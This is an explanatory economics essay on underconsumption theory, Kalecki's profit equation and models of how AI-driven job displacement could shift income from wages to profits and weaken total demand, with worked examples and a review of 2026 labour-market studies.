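To explain why firms hold back, Keynes compared the return they expect with the interest rate. Suppose a firm can borrow at 5% and expects a machine to earn 6% a year on its cost. The firm will buy the machine. If a fall in consumption reduces the expected return to 4%, the firm will buy it only if interest falls below 4%. Hobson and Mummery had expected critics to say that interest would fall and restore the balance, but Keynes thought that Hobson and Mummery could not answer this objection properly because they had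 "no independent theory of the rate of interest". In his own theory, the rate depends on the quantity of money and on people's desire to hold it, so extra saving need not bring it down far enough.

Keynes's version also implies that trying to save more may not raise total saving. Suppose owners in the example economy decide to save 25 of their 40 instead of 20, while firms still invest 20. Consumption drops and output falls to 80. Owners now earn only 32, and saving five-eighths of that gives them 20, as before. Geerolf (2020), in *The Paradox of Thrift*, quotes the passage in which Keynes concluded more generally that a greater tendency to save holds back the growth of capital when the economy is below full employment and helps it only at full employment.

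### Kalecki's profit equation

Kalecki arrived at a similar theory by asking where profits come from. Kalecki (1971), in *Selected Essays*, first considers an economy with no government or foreign trade, in which workers spend everything they earn. Total income then equals total spending as follows:

wages + profits = workers' consumption + owners' consumption + investment

Since wages equal workers' consumption, they cancel:

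profits = owners' consumption + investment

In the example economy, profits of 40 equal owners' consumption of 20 plus investment of 20.

Kalecki (1968), in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, derived the same result from Marx's division of industry into departments. Applied to the example economy, with the same wage share in each department, it looks like this:

| | Machines | Owners' consumer goods | Workers' consumer goods | Total |
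|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 12 | 12 | 36 | 60 |
| Profits | 8 | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| Output | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |

Firms that make workers' goods pay their own workers 36, and those workers spend it on workers' goods. The firms sell the remaining 24 of their output to workers in the other two departments, where wages are 12 in each. Profits on workers' goods therefore equal the wages paid for making machines and owners' goods. The wage-gap argument leaves out these purchases by other firms' workers. Kalecki noted that Marx had used the relationship only for an economy growing at a steady rate, although it holds whenever unsold stocks are not piling up.

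The equation would be true whichever way causation ran, but Kalecki argued that owners' spending determines their profits. Owners decided on this year's investment and consumption earlier, partly in response to earlier profits, so this year's profits cannot have determined that spending. An owner can also choose to order a machine, but cannot choose how much customers will buy. *Some Intuition on the Profit Equation, Courtesy of Kalecki*, a post on the blog heteconomist, gives the example of owners who become more optimistic and order more machines. Machine makers then hire more workers, who spend their wages on goods from other firms and raise those firms' profits.

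This reverses the usual idea that somebody must save before anyone can invest. If one owner pays for a factory out of cash reserves, the cash ends up with other owners as profit. If a bank lends the money, other owners accumulate matching deposits. They can use those deposits to buy the first owner's bonds, and the first owner can then repay the bank. Kalecki concluded that investment "finances itself", so the supply of savings cannot determine the interest rate.

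With a government and foreign trade, the equation gains three terms:

profits = owners' consumption + investment + budget deficit + export surplus − workers' saving

A budget deficit raises profits because businesses and households receive more from the government than they pay in taxes. An export surplus also raises profits because foreigners spend more on the country's goods than its residents spend on imports. Saving by workers reduces profits because businesses don't get those wages back as sales.

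Kalecki compared the equation with American figures for 1929 to 1940. Profits after tax, at 1939 prices, fell from $33.7 billion in 1929 to $17.6 billion in 1933, while the sum of investment, the budget deficit and the export surplus fell from about $14 billion to $3.4 billion. Profits followed this sum with a lag of about three months and a correlation of 0.986. *Kalecki's determination of profit*, which used American data for 1947 to 1985 and a one-year lag, found that the model explained 96% of the variation in profits. These close fits are weaker evidence that investment drives profits than they appear to be, because both are parts of the same accounting identity and would tend to move together even if profits drove investment.

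### When the old theory is right

Under Kalecki's equation, lower wages can also leave goods unsold if investment does not rise. Suppose the wage share in the example economy falls from 60% to 50%, but firms still invest only 20. At an output of 100, owners would receive 50 and save 25, which is 5 more than firms want to invest. Output therefore falls to 80, where wages are 40, down from 60. Owners now keep half of each sale instead of two-fifths, but they sell less, so their profits remain at 40.

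Kalecki reached the same conclusion for an economy in which firms gain more power to raise prices above costs. Past investment decisions determine total profit, so real wages and output fall until the larger profit share yields the same total profit as before. This outcome is close to what Rodbertus and Hobson feared.

A lower wage share leaves goods unsold only if owners save more of the income they gain than workers would have, and investment does not rise enough to absorb the difference. In the example, moving 10 from workers, who save nothing, to owners, who save half, adds 5 to planned saving. If owners consumed everything, as they do in Marx's example, neither planned saving nor total sales would change. If investment rose by 5, as in the earlier case where it reached 25, it would absorb the added saving and all the goods would still sell.

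The same reasoning answers Durbin's question to Hobson about whether an economy with equal incomes would be in balance if everyone became thrifty enough to keep total saving as high as before. If everyone in the example economy saved a fifth of their income, saving at potential output would still be 20, and firms would still have to invest 20. Inequality therefore affects total demand only by changing how much people save or how much firms invest. Hobson did not answer directly, but said that a more equal society could make good use of more saving, because higher consumption would give firms a reason to invest.

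This also makes sense of Rodbertus's distinction between a constant wage share and a falling one. If the share stays at 60%, firms have to invest 20% of potential output every year, so investment has to keep pace with output. If it falls to 50% and then to 40%, they have to invest 25% and then 30%, so investment has to grow faster than output.

The first condition seems to have held in the United States. Kalecki estimated from the 1929–40 figures that owners consumed roughly 25 to 30 cents of each additional dollar of profit. The estimates for 1947 to 1985 imply only about 6 cents. Both estimates come from models that assume investment causes profits, so they are no more certain than that assumption.

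The second condition is harder to settle. Kalecki's assumption that past decisions fix investment is reasonable for a few months or a year, since firms cannot redesign a half-built factory whenever sales change. Over a longer period, higher profit margins or lower interest rates might encourage firms to invest more. The Marxists Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky and Rosa Luxemburg disagreed about whether investment could keep growing without matching growth in consumption. Weak sales might instead lead firms to invest less. If they cut investment from 20 to 15 while the wage share is 50%, output falls to 60 and profits fall to 30, so owners as a group earn less than they did when they paid higher wages.

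## Where a displaced worker's wage goes and how much of it is spent

When AI takes over a job, the wage the worker loses goes to someone else. The effect on total sales depends on who gets the money and how much of it they spend.

Suppose an insurer replaces a clerk who earns a wage *w* of $60,000 a year with an AI system that does the same work at a cost *c* of $12,000. The $12,000 goes to an AI company, which passes some of it on to data centres, chip makers and electricity suppliers. All of these businesses pay out part of what they receive as wages. The other $48,000, or *w* − *c*, stays with the insurer, which can keep it as profit or pass it to customers through lower premiums.

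If $4,000 of the AI bill becomes wages, $8,000 becomes profit, and the insurer keeps its whole saving, workers as a group lose $56,000 a year and owners gain the same amount, so total income doesn't change. In the table, as in the example economy, workers spend everything they earn and owners spend half. The table excludes taxes and unemployment benefits.

| | Insurer keeps the saving | Insurer passes on half |
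|---|---|---|
| Clerk's spending | −$60,000 | −$60,000 |
| Spending by workers at AI suppliers | +$4,000 | +$4,000 |
| Owners' spending | +$28,000 | +$16,000 |
| Customers' spending on other things | 0 | +$24,000 |
| Change in other businesses' sales | −$28,000 | −$16,000 |

In both columns, the lost sales equal the money that reaches owners multiplied by the difference between workers' and owners' propensities to consume. Owners receive $56,000 in the first column and $32,000 in the second, and they spend 50 cents less of each dollar than workers do.

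Hardly any of these lost sales are the insurer's own, because the clerk spent little on its policies. The harm that one firm's wage cuts do to other firms' sales is a demand externality, and a recent model called the AI Layoff Trap is based on it.

Competition affects how the saving is divided. If every insurer can rent the same AI, they will probably have to cut premiums. If one AI company has no serious rivals, it can raise *c* and take much of the saving. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve described similar alternatives for the whole economy in November 2026, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Barr said AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", or a few winning companies could direct most of the gains to their owners.

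If a country rents its AI from abroad, the $12,000 leaves the country, and the demand returns only if foreigners spend more on its exports.

### What happens if the clerk finds other work

If the clerk finds another job that pays $40,000, she has that much to spend again, but her new employer also has at least $40,000 of extra output to sell. Her new wage therefore buys about as much as she adds to supply. The job solves most of her own problem, but the $28,000 that owners are not spending is still missing from demand.

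New kinds of work can raise the share of income that goes to workers. In their 2019 article *Automation and New Tasks*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compare automation, which shifts tasks from people to machines, with the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage. They estimate that the two roughly balanced in the United States for four decades after the Second World War, and that automation has outpaced the creation of new tasks since the late 1980s.

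Displacement can also lower the pay of people who keep their jobs, because displaced workers compete with them. If a million clerks earning $60,000 each lose their jobs, they lose $60 billion in wages. If the extra competition also cuts pay by 2% for 100 million other workers on the same wage, those workers lose $120 billion. But lower pay also shrinks *w* − *c*, which makes AI less attractive to employers and slows further displacement.

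### Jobs and pay in 2026

So far, AI has moved little wage income in this way. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no evidence of widespread job losses in monthly records from the payroll company ADP, which covered 3.5 to 5 million employees at a fixed set of US firms. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

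The study found a large difference among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help them work.

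Firms did this mostly by hiring fewer young people, while dismissals and resignations fell. In the earlier example, a clerk leaves the insurer for her own reasons and the insurer doesn't hire a graduate to replace her. Its wage bill shrinks as much as if it had dismissed her, but the graduate is the one who goes without the wage.

It is uncertain how much of this AI caused. Employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which could be due to chance. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. However, the gap kept growing through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and a policy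 brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would be small relative to the economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and 57% of them were in exposed occupations in 2022. The gap is therefore at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, and a smaller share of wages, because young workers earn less than average.

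New graduates may also be taking worse-paid jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has looked for disruption across the whole labour market. Its researchers explained in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the jobs most at risk should make up a shrinking share of employment. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was in wide use. It also found no visible relationship between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. Kelly (2026), in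 *One chart shows AI's jobs impact*, reported in June that the lab's tracking still showed no major unemployment from AI. The Yale and Stanford findings are compatible, since a sharp drop in hiring for one small age group barely changes the mix of occupations nationwide.

Studies disagree about pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They estimate that after 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations with high AI use, with no detectable change in employment. The lowest-paid quarter did worst. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that employment adjusted but base pay did not.

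Edlich and Slok put the lost labour income at $28 billion a year, which they consider conservative. US employees earn about $16 trillion a year in pay and benefits, so the loss is less than 0.2% of the total. If all $28 billion went to owners who spend 50 cents less of each dollar than the workers did, consumption would fall by $14 billion, or about 0.04% of GDP. Displacement would have to be many times larger for the lost spending to be visible in national statistics.

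### A record-low labour share in a growing economy

The labour share was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and International Business Times expects 2026 to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Meanwhile, corporate earnings rose 23% over the year to the third quarter, while GDP, not adjusted for inflation, rose 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026).

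Total pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If total income grows by 6% while the labour share drops from 50.6% to 49.6%, total pay still grows by almost 4%. Workers could then buy more, provided prices rose by less than their pay.

Sales held up as well. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation in the third quarter, led by investment, consumer spending and government spending, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Consumer spending and business and housing investment together grew at 5.8%. In *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn wrote that momentum in total demand seemed sustained, although the forecasts he included put growth in the following quarter at 2.9%.

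These figures count against the simplest underconsumption theory, which predicts unsold goods whenever workers' share is low enough. But they are a poor test of what mass displacement would do, because AI has displaced few workers so far. Most of the fall in the labour share also happened before 2010. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the share for nonfarm businesses at 66.2% in late 1960 and 53.7% in early 2026, but it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010.

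Investment was also rising, partly because of spending on data centres. By the formula for the demand gap, rising investment can absorb owners' extra saving. The third quarter therefore cannot show what would happen if the labour share kept falling and investment stopped growing, and fast growth does not rule out a demand gap.

### How much people spend from wages, dividends and stock gains

The propensities of 1 and 0.5 in the example economy are invented. Economists have measured real ones in several ways, mostly by studying people whose income changed for reasons unrelated to their own plans.

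In 2008 the US government sent tax rebates on dates that depended on the last digits of people's Social Security numbers, so the timing was effectively random. Jonathan Parker and colleagues compared households that had received the money with those still waiting. They estimated in 2013 that households spent 50% to 90% of the rebate within about three months, including spending on cars. Other economists have since argued that the method overstates the effect. Andreas Fagereng, Martin Holm and Gisle Natvik used Norwegian tax records to study lottery winners, and found in a 2021 paper that winners spent about half of the prize within a year. Winners with little money in the bank spent a larger share.

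These are responses to one-off windfalls, but a worker whose occupation disappears loses income for years and cannot cover the loss from savings for long. Using bank records of unemployed Americans, Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel reported in 2019 that spending fell by about 12% when unemployment benefits ran out, even though people knew the date in advance. A marginal propensity to consume near 1 is therefore reasonable for a permanent loss of wages with no replacement income.

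When owners' income rises, their spending may rise by a smaller percentage, even if they expect the increase to last. The economist Ludwig Straub estimated that American households whose long-run income is 10% higher consume only about 7% more. If so, the rich save a larger share of their income than everyone else.

Much capital income is never paid out to shareholders. When a company retains its profit, its shares become more valuable, and shareholders can spend that gain only by selling shares or borrowing. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek compared US counties where residents own a lot of stock with counties where they own little. When the market rises, restaurants, shops and other local businesses add more jobs in the counties where residents own more stock. From the size of the difference, they estimated in 2021 that people spend about 3.2 cents a year of each extra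 dollar of stock wealth.

*Stock Market Returns and Consumption*, a 2020 article by Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Kaveh Majlesi, used Swedish records of individual shareholdings to separate stock gains from dividends. People in the bottom half of the wealth distribution spent about 23% of a gain, and people in the top 30% spent about 3%. Both groups spent a considerably larger share of their dividends. Owners' spending may therefore depend on whether AI companies pay out their profits or retain them.

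Retained profits that last can support much more demand than three cents on the dollar, because investors value shares at a multiple of yearly profit. If that multiple is 20, a permanent $1 increase in yearly profit adds $20 to shareholders' wealth. At 3.2 cents per dollar of added wealth, shareholders would spend 64 cents more a year, which is above the 50 cents assumed in the example. The 3.2-cent estimate comes from ordinary market movements and may not hold for gains on the scale of an AI transformation.

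Spending of this kind also depends on confidence in future profits. Hoham and Yang, in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, simulated how US households would respond to two year-long shocks. Total consumption fell only slightly when unemployment rose from 4% to 6%, partly because unemployed people received benefits. It fell much more when the return on assets dropped from 4% to zero. When the rich did more of the spending, consumption was a little less sensitive to the first shock and a little more sensitive to the second. Neither shock resembles the permanent loss of a large part of all wages.

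### The top tenth's share of US spending

An economy that depends on the rich for its sales is less hypothetical if they already make half of all consumer purchases. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics estimated that the top tenth of Americans by income accounted for 49.2% of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) reported that this was the highest share since 1989. A later column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) gives 45.8% for 2025, after Moody's changed its method to allow for taxes. The official Consumer Expenditure Survey gives 22.9% for 2024, about half of Moody's estimates.

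The estimates differ because nobody observes everything the rich buy. Moody's estimates each group's income, subtracts estimated saving and treats the rest as spending, so any error in its saving figures becomes an error in its spending figures. The official survey asks people directly, but the richest are reluctant to answer. *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich, 2026) reports that the survey now captures less than 60% of the consumer spending in the national accounts. A prototype government series that corrects for some of what the survey misses puts the top tenth's share of spending at 25.7% in 2023.

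The economist Antoine Levy argues that Moody's figure is implausibly high. Most estimates give the top tenth 30% to 37% of income after taxes and benefits, and since they save more than others, their share of spending should be even lower. Suppose their share of income is 34% and households as a whole spend 95% of their income. The top tenth would then be spending 128% of their income by Moody's figure and 64% by the survey's. People can spend more than their income by selling shares or borrowing against them, because stock gains don't count as income in these statistics, but the whole top tenth is unlikely to do so on this scale year after year.

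The trend is also disputed. Zandi is more confident that the top tenth's share of spending has risen than he is about its level. Beacon Economics, a consultancy, says his figures are almost certainly wrong about both. Hoham and Yang used a version of his method and found only a modest increase for the top fifth, from 53% of spending in the 1990s to 57% in the 2020s. The prototype government series shows a slight fall for the top tenth, from 26.3% in 2000. Liebergen (2026), in *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing*, reported new data suggesting that the gap had begun to close, although some economists suspected that borrowing made the data misleading.

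None of these figures measures the spending of owners as the example economy defines them. The top tenth includes many surgeons, lawyers and software engineers who live mainly on their salaries. If AI displaced them, much of the spending that now looks independent of ordinary wages would disappear too.

### Inequality and total demand

Higher saving by the rich causes a shortage of demand only if nobody else spends the money. In their 2020 paper *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi found that saving by the richest 1% of Americans had risen greatly since the early 1980s without a matching rise in investment. Much of the money instead financed borrowing by other households and, after the 2008 financial crisis, by the government.

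In those decades, borrowers spent what the rich saved. This gives some support to the old over-saving theories, since more saving did not automatically lead to more investment in machines. It also suggests that sales can stay healthy for a long time while labour's share of income falls. But displaced workers are poor candidates for loans, so household borrowing would be less likely to replace the lost spending if AI removed wages on a large scale.

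In their 2018 paper *Inequality and Aggregate Demand*, Adrien Auclert and Matthew Rognlie modeled how much inequality affects demand. To find the initial effect of a temporary change in inequality, they multiply each household's gain or loss by its propensity to consume and add up the results. If every household had the same propensity, the gains and losses would cancel. A permanent rise in inequality can do more damage in their model, because saving rises year after year. It can cause a lasting slump when interest rates cannot fall far enough, though investment and government deficits reduce the damage. The model covers inequality in earnings between households, so it does not directly describe a shift from wages to profits.

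Other economists have tried to measure the effect of such a shift. They call demand wage-led if a higher wage share raises total spending, and profit-led if it lowers it. Either is possible, because a higher wage share usually raises consumption but may reduce investment and make exports more expensive. In a 2012 paper for the International Labour Organization, Özlem Onaran and Giorgos Galanis estimated these three effects separately for members of the G20 group of large economies. The effect on consumption was larger than the effect on investment in every country, and some countries were profit-led only because of trade. Countries cannot all increase their net exports at once, and Onaran and Galanis estimated that if the wage share fell by one percentage point everywhere at the same time, world output would fall by about 0.36%.

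Nelson Barbosa-Filho and Lance Taylor reached the opposite conclusion for the United States in 2006. They found demand to be profit-led, using a method that allowed output and the wage share to influence each other over the business cycle. The disagreement may partly reflect different time horizons. Profits tend to recover before wages after a recession, which can make a high profit share look like the cause of growth. Robert Blecker argued in 2016 that demand is more likely to be profit-led in the short run and wage-led in the long run. All of these estimates come from fairly small changes in the wage share, so they are a weak guide to what would happen if AI halved it.

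### The example economy with AI

Suppose AI raises potential output in the example economy from 100 to 130 and cuts the wage share from 60% to 30%. Before AI, 100 workers each earned 0.6. Pay per worker stays the same, so total wages of 39 (30% of 130) are enough to pay 65 of them. At first, nobody would pay for any work the other 35 can do.

If the economy produced 130, owners would receive 91 and workers 39. Workers would spend all of their income, owners would spend half of theirs (45.5), and firms would still invest 20. Total spending would be 104.5, leaving a demand gap of 25.5.

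Most of this gap comes from the shift in income from workers to owners. With a wage share of 60%, workers would have received 78 of the 130. They receive 39 less than that, and owners save half of the 39, which accounts for 19.5 of the gap. The other 6 arises because saving grows with output while investment stays at 20.

Firms cannot sell 130, so they cut production until owners save only as much as firms invest:

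output = 20 ÷ (0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 57

At that level wages are about 17, enough to employ 29 workers. AI displaced 35 people directly, and another 36 lose their jobs because demand falls short. By Kalecki's equation, owners still receive 40, the same as before AI.

The result depends heavily on how much of their income workers and owners are assumed to spend. If workers spent 90% and owners 65%, the original economy would still sell its output of 100. The same AI would then create a gap of about 16, and output would settle near 73.

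Owners could also close the gap by themselves if they spent 78% of their income on the 71 of the 130 that workers and firms do not buy.

| | Before AI | With AI, owners spend 50% | With AI, owners spend 78% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 57 | 130 |
| Workers' purchases | 60 | 17 | 39 |
| Owners' purchases | 20 | 20 | 71 |
| Investment | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Workers with jobs | 100 | 29 | 65 |

In the last column, owners buy more than half of everything, so production shifts toward what they want. Firms that made cheap furniture and family cars switch to yachts, private clinics and second homes, as Hanson expected when he argued with Ford. For this to happen, owners have to buy new goods and services rather than old paintings or plots of land.

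This economy has no demand gap, and firms have no trouble finding customers, even though 35 of its 100 workers have no income and can't buy anything.

The displaced would do better if owners wanted services that only people can provide, such as live music or a human tutor. Suppose owners still spend 71, but use 21 of it to hire the 35 displaced workers at their old wage of 0.6 each. Output rises to 151 because it now includes these services. Workers again earn and spend 60, owners buy goods worth 50, firms invest 20, and everything sells. Owners spend the same amount in both cases, so whether the displaced have any income depends on what owners buy.

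## Models in which AI automation lowers total demand

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), written with Alap Shah, brought the fear of an AI slump to Wall Street in February 2026. It is a fictional memo to investors dated June 2028, by which time unemployment has reached 10.2%, US share prices are 38% below their peak, and labour's share of GDP has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction, but share prices fell that week. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the fall might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction".

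At the start of the story, AI does everything its investors hoped for. Firms lay off white-collar workers, and profits and productivity rise. But the people who lost their jobs spend less, which shrinks margins at businesses that sell to consumers. Those businesses respond by buying more AI and laying off more people. A product manager who earned $180,000 now drives for Uber for $45,000, and people like her push down other drivers' pay. Citrini calls this a loop "with no natural brake". By mid-2027 the economy is in recession.

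The memo uses the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. This is hard to picture in one of the memo's own examples. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million, of which AI suppliers receive $15 million and the company keeps $15 million. According to the memo, companies put their record profits back into AI computing. In that case, somebody still spends the whole $30 million, but on chips, buildings and electricity. Some of that spending goes abroad, since Taiwan does well in the memo's scenario.

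Other parts of the story explain a recession better. Professionals who still have jobs save more because they expect to lose them too. Software companies default on their loans, and lenders begin to doubt mortgages that were sound when they made them. Fear and tighter credit can reduce total spending even if every dollar of lost wages becomes profit.

### The reply that production creates income

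The large trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) published a rebuttal within days, which Fortune (2026) attributes to Citadel strategist Frank Flight. Flight argued that when AI makes production cheaper, either prices fall and customers can afford more, or profits rise and owners can spend or invest them. Owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but they still spend some of it. Flight added that if measured output is rising, at least one of consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports must be rising too.

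Cingari (2026), in *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*, reports a similar reply from the researcher Gerard MacDonell, who appealed to Say's law. In MacDonell's summary, production generates income for someone "who is likely to spend it".

The accounting argument works against Ghost GDP, but the same accounts balance when output and spending fall together, as they do in the memo from 2027 onwards. MacDonell's version depends on the word "likely", which he supported by saying that the US economy was short of supply, not demand, and that the Federal Reserve could still cut interest rates.

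Flight also argued that replacing white-collar workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than firms currently use. The extra demand would push up the price of computing power, and firms would stop automating any task that a person could do more cheaply. This would slow the loop if chips and electricity remained scarce, but it would have less effect if the cost of AI work kept falling, as Citrini assumed.

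Flight concluded that a lasting slump would require faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, unlimited growth in computing, hardly any new investment and no government response. Some of these conditions are stricter than necessary, because a demand gap opens whenever planned saving at potential output rises by more than planned investment. A fall of a few percentage points in the labour share could be enough to open one. The consultancy Capital Economics described a milder danger, in which demand and income could fall if a few technology firms receive most of the gains from AI as excess profits and save them.

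### The AI Layoff Trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask why firms would keep automating if they could all see that it was costing them customers. In their model, *N* identical firms sell the same product. A worker costs *w* and an AI system that does the same job costs *c*, so each replacement saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Displaced workers recover a fraction η (eta) of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ (lambda) of their income on the industry's product. Each replacement therefore reduces the industry's sales by

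ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

The firm that replaces the worker loses only ℓ/*N*, because all the firms share the industry's sales equally.

Suppose a firm saves $42,000 by replacing a clerk who earns $60,000 with AI that costs 30% as much, or $18,000. The clerk recovers 30% of her lost wage, so her income falls by $42,000. If workers spend half their income on the industry's product, the industry loses $21,000 in sales. If ten firms share that loss equally, her employer loses $2,100 and its rivals lose the other $18,900.

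Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so firms start with the easiest. If a firm has already automated a fraction α (alpha) of its jobs, the next one costs *k*α to integrate. The firm stops when this cost uses up the saving minus its own lost sales. If all the firms acted together to maximize their total profit, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop earlier:

each firm's own choice: α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*) ÷ *k*

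best choice for all firms together: α = (*s* − ℓ) ÷ *k*

excess automation: ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) ÷ *k*

These formulas hold as long as both choices lie between 0 and 100%. With the clerk's figures and an invented *k* of $84,000, the best choice for all firms together is to automate 25% of jobs. What they actually do depends on how many firms there are:

| Firms in the industry | Share of jobs each firm automates |
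|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 47.5% |
| Very many | 50% |

When there are very many firms, they automate twice as much as they would if they chose together. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give the same ratio for these wage and spending figures, and it doesn't depend on *k*.

The extra automation hurts owners as well as workers. If every firm stops at 25%, profits rise by $2,625 a year for each job the firms started with. At 50%, lost sales and integration costs cancel out the saving, so profits are the same as if no firm had automated. Workers lose 35% of their income instead of 17.5%.

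Firms that foresee the fall in demand still automate, because their rivals' automation reduces their sales by the same amount whatever they do. Automating half its jobs is each firm's dominant strategy, meaning that it is the most profitable choice whether the others automate all of their jobs or none. Better AI makes the problem worse, because if AI produces more than a worker would, each firm also automates in the hope of taking customers from its rivals. They all expand together, so none of them gains any. Falling wages reduce the saving from automation, but each firm still bears the same small fraction of the lost sales it causes.

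### Why a basic income leaves the incentive unchanged

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then consider which policies would reduce the excess automation. A basic income does not reduce it, because it adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm replaces its clerk. Replacing her still saves $42,000 and costs the firm $2,100 in sales, so the firm makes the same decision. A tax on profits of, say, 30% does not change the decision either, because the choice that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it.

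A tax on each automated job does change the decision. With ten firms, the right tax is $18,900, equal to the sales that rivals lose. It reduces the saving from $42,000 to $23,100. Subtracting the firm's own lost sales leaves $21,000, and the firm stops automating at 25%, the level the firms would have chosen together. To collect the tax, the government would have to find out which jobs AI was doing. A country that imposed it alone might also drive automation abroad.

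Other policies help only partly. Retraining displaced workers and paying benefits specifically to them replaces more of their lost income, so each layoff costs the industry less in sales. Sharing profits with workers helps too, but firms wouldn't do it voluntarily, because with ten firms, a firm that gave its workers a dollar would get back only five cents in sales. The firms could also agree to limit automation, but each would gain by breaking the agreement.

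These results are about how many jobs firms automate. A basic income still adds to sales in the model, so it can provide firms with customers even though it doesn't slow the layoffs. But higher sales may attract new firms, and each firm then bears an even smaller share of the sales lost to its own automation.

### Where the money goes in the Layoff Trap

The AI Layoff Trap is weaker evidence of a shortage of total demand than it first appears. In the paper's basic model, AI does each job exactly as well as a worker, so output stays the same. Firms sell everything they make because the price falls until they can. The industry takes in less money, but no machines stand idle.

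The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product, and that none of the $18,000 the insurer pays for AI returns to the industry as sales. Since workers spend only half their income on the product, the industry is only part of the economy, and other industries may gain the sales it loses.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single industry understates the harm, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. That is true of the workers' lost spending, but owners and AI suppliers also spread their new income across industries, so including more industries in the analysis could make the estimated harm smaller or larger.

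In an extension, owners spend part of their capital income on the product. When integration costs nothing, automation stops reducing the industry's sales once owners spend at least ℓ/*s* of that income on it. With the clerk's figures, this is $21,000 ÷ $42,000, or half. The clerk is $42,000 poorer and the owners are $42,000 richer, so sales do not fall if owners spend as large a fraction on the product as she did. This condition is hard to meet if owners save much more than workers, but easier if AI suppliers and their employees buy the product too. The owners and suppliers together receive $60,000, so they would need to spend only 35% of it on the product to replace the lost $21,000.

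When integration is costly, some excess automation remains even if owners spend half of their new income. The last jobs a firm automates save it almost nothing after integration costs, so automating them gives its owners little more to spend. But those costs are income for the engineers and consultants who do the integration, and the model leaves out their spending.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, especially in industries with many small competitors. US corporate earnings rose 23% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, so there is no sign of this in the economy as a whole. That doesn't refute the model, because they expect the effect only when displacement is much larger and faster than it has been so far.

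### A slump at a fixed interest rate

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model a whole economy, so spending cannot simply move to another industry. Workers spend all their wages. Owners value wealth for its own sake and save a larger part of each extra dollar as they get richer. AI lets machines do tasks that used to need people, which raises potential output and capital's share of income. Wages adjust slowly, so the economy can produce less than its potential.

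Suppose the central bank keeps the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after inflation, where it was before AI. Because workers spend all their wages, Kalecki's profit equation applies:

capital share × output = owners' consumption + investment

In the simplest version of the model, firms invest just enough to replace worn-out machines. Owners' consumption depends on their wealth, and their wealth depends on capital income and the interest rate. With the interest rate fixed, only one level of capital income balances the equation. AI doesn't change that level, so:

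old capital share × old output = new capital share × new output

new output ÷ old output = old capital share ÷ new capital share

In their numerical example, output starts at 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to capital. AI raises the capital share from 40% to 43%, but capital income stays at 40, so output falls by about 7%, to about 93, and wages fall to about 53. If the economy had stayed at full employment, the same AI would eventually have raised output by 10%.

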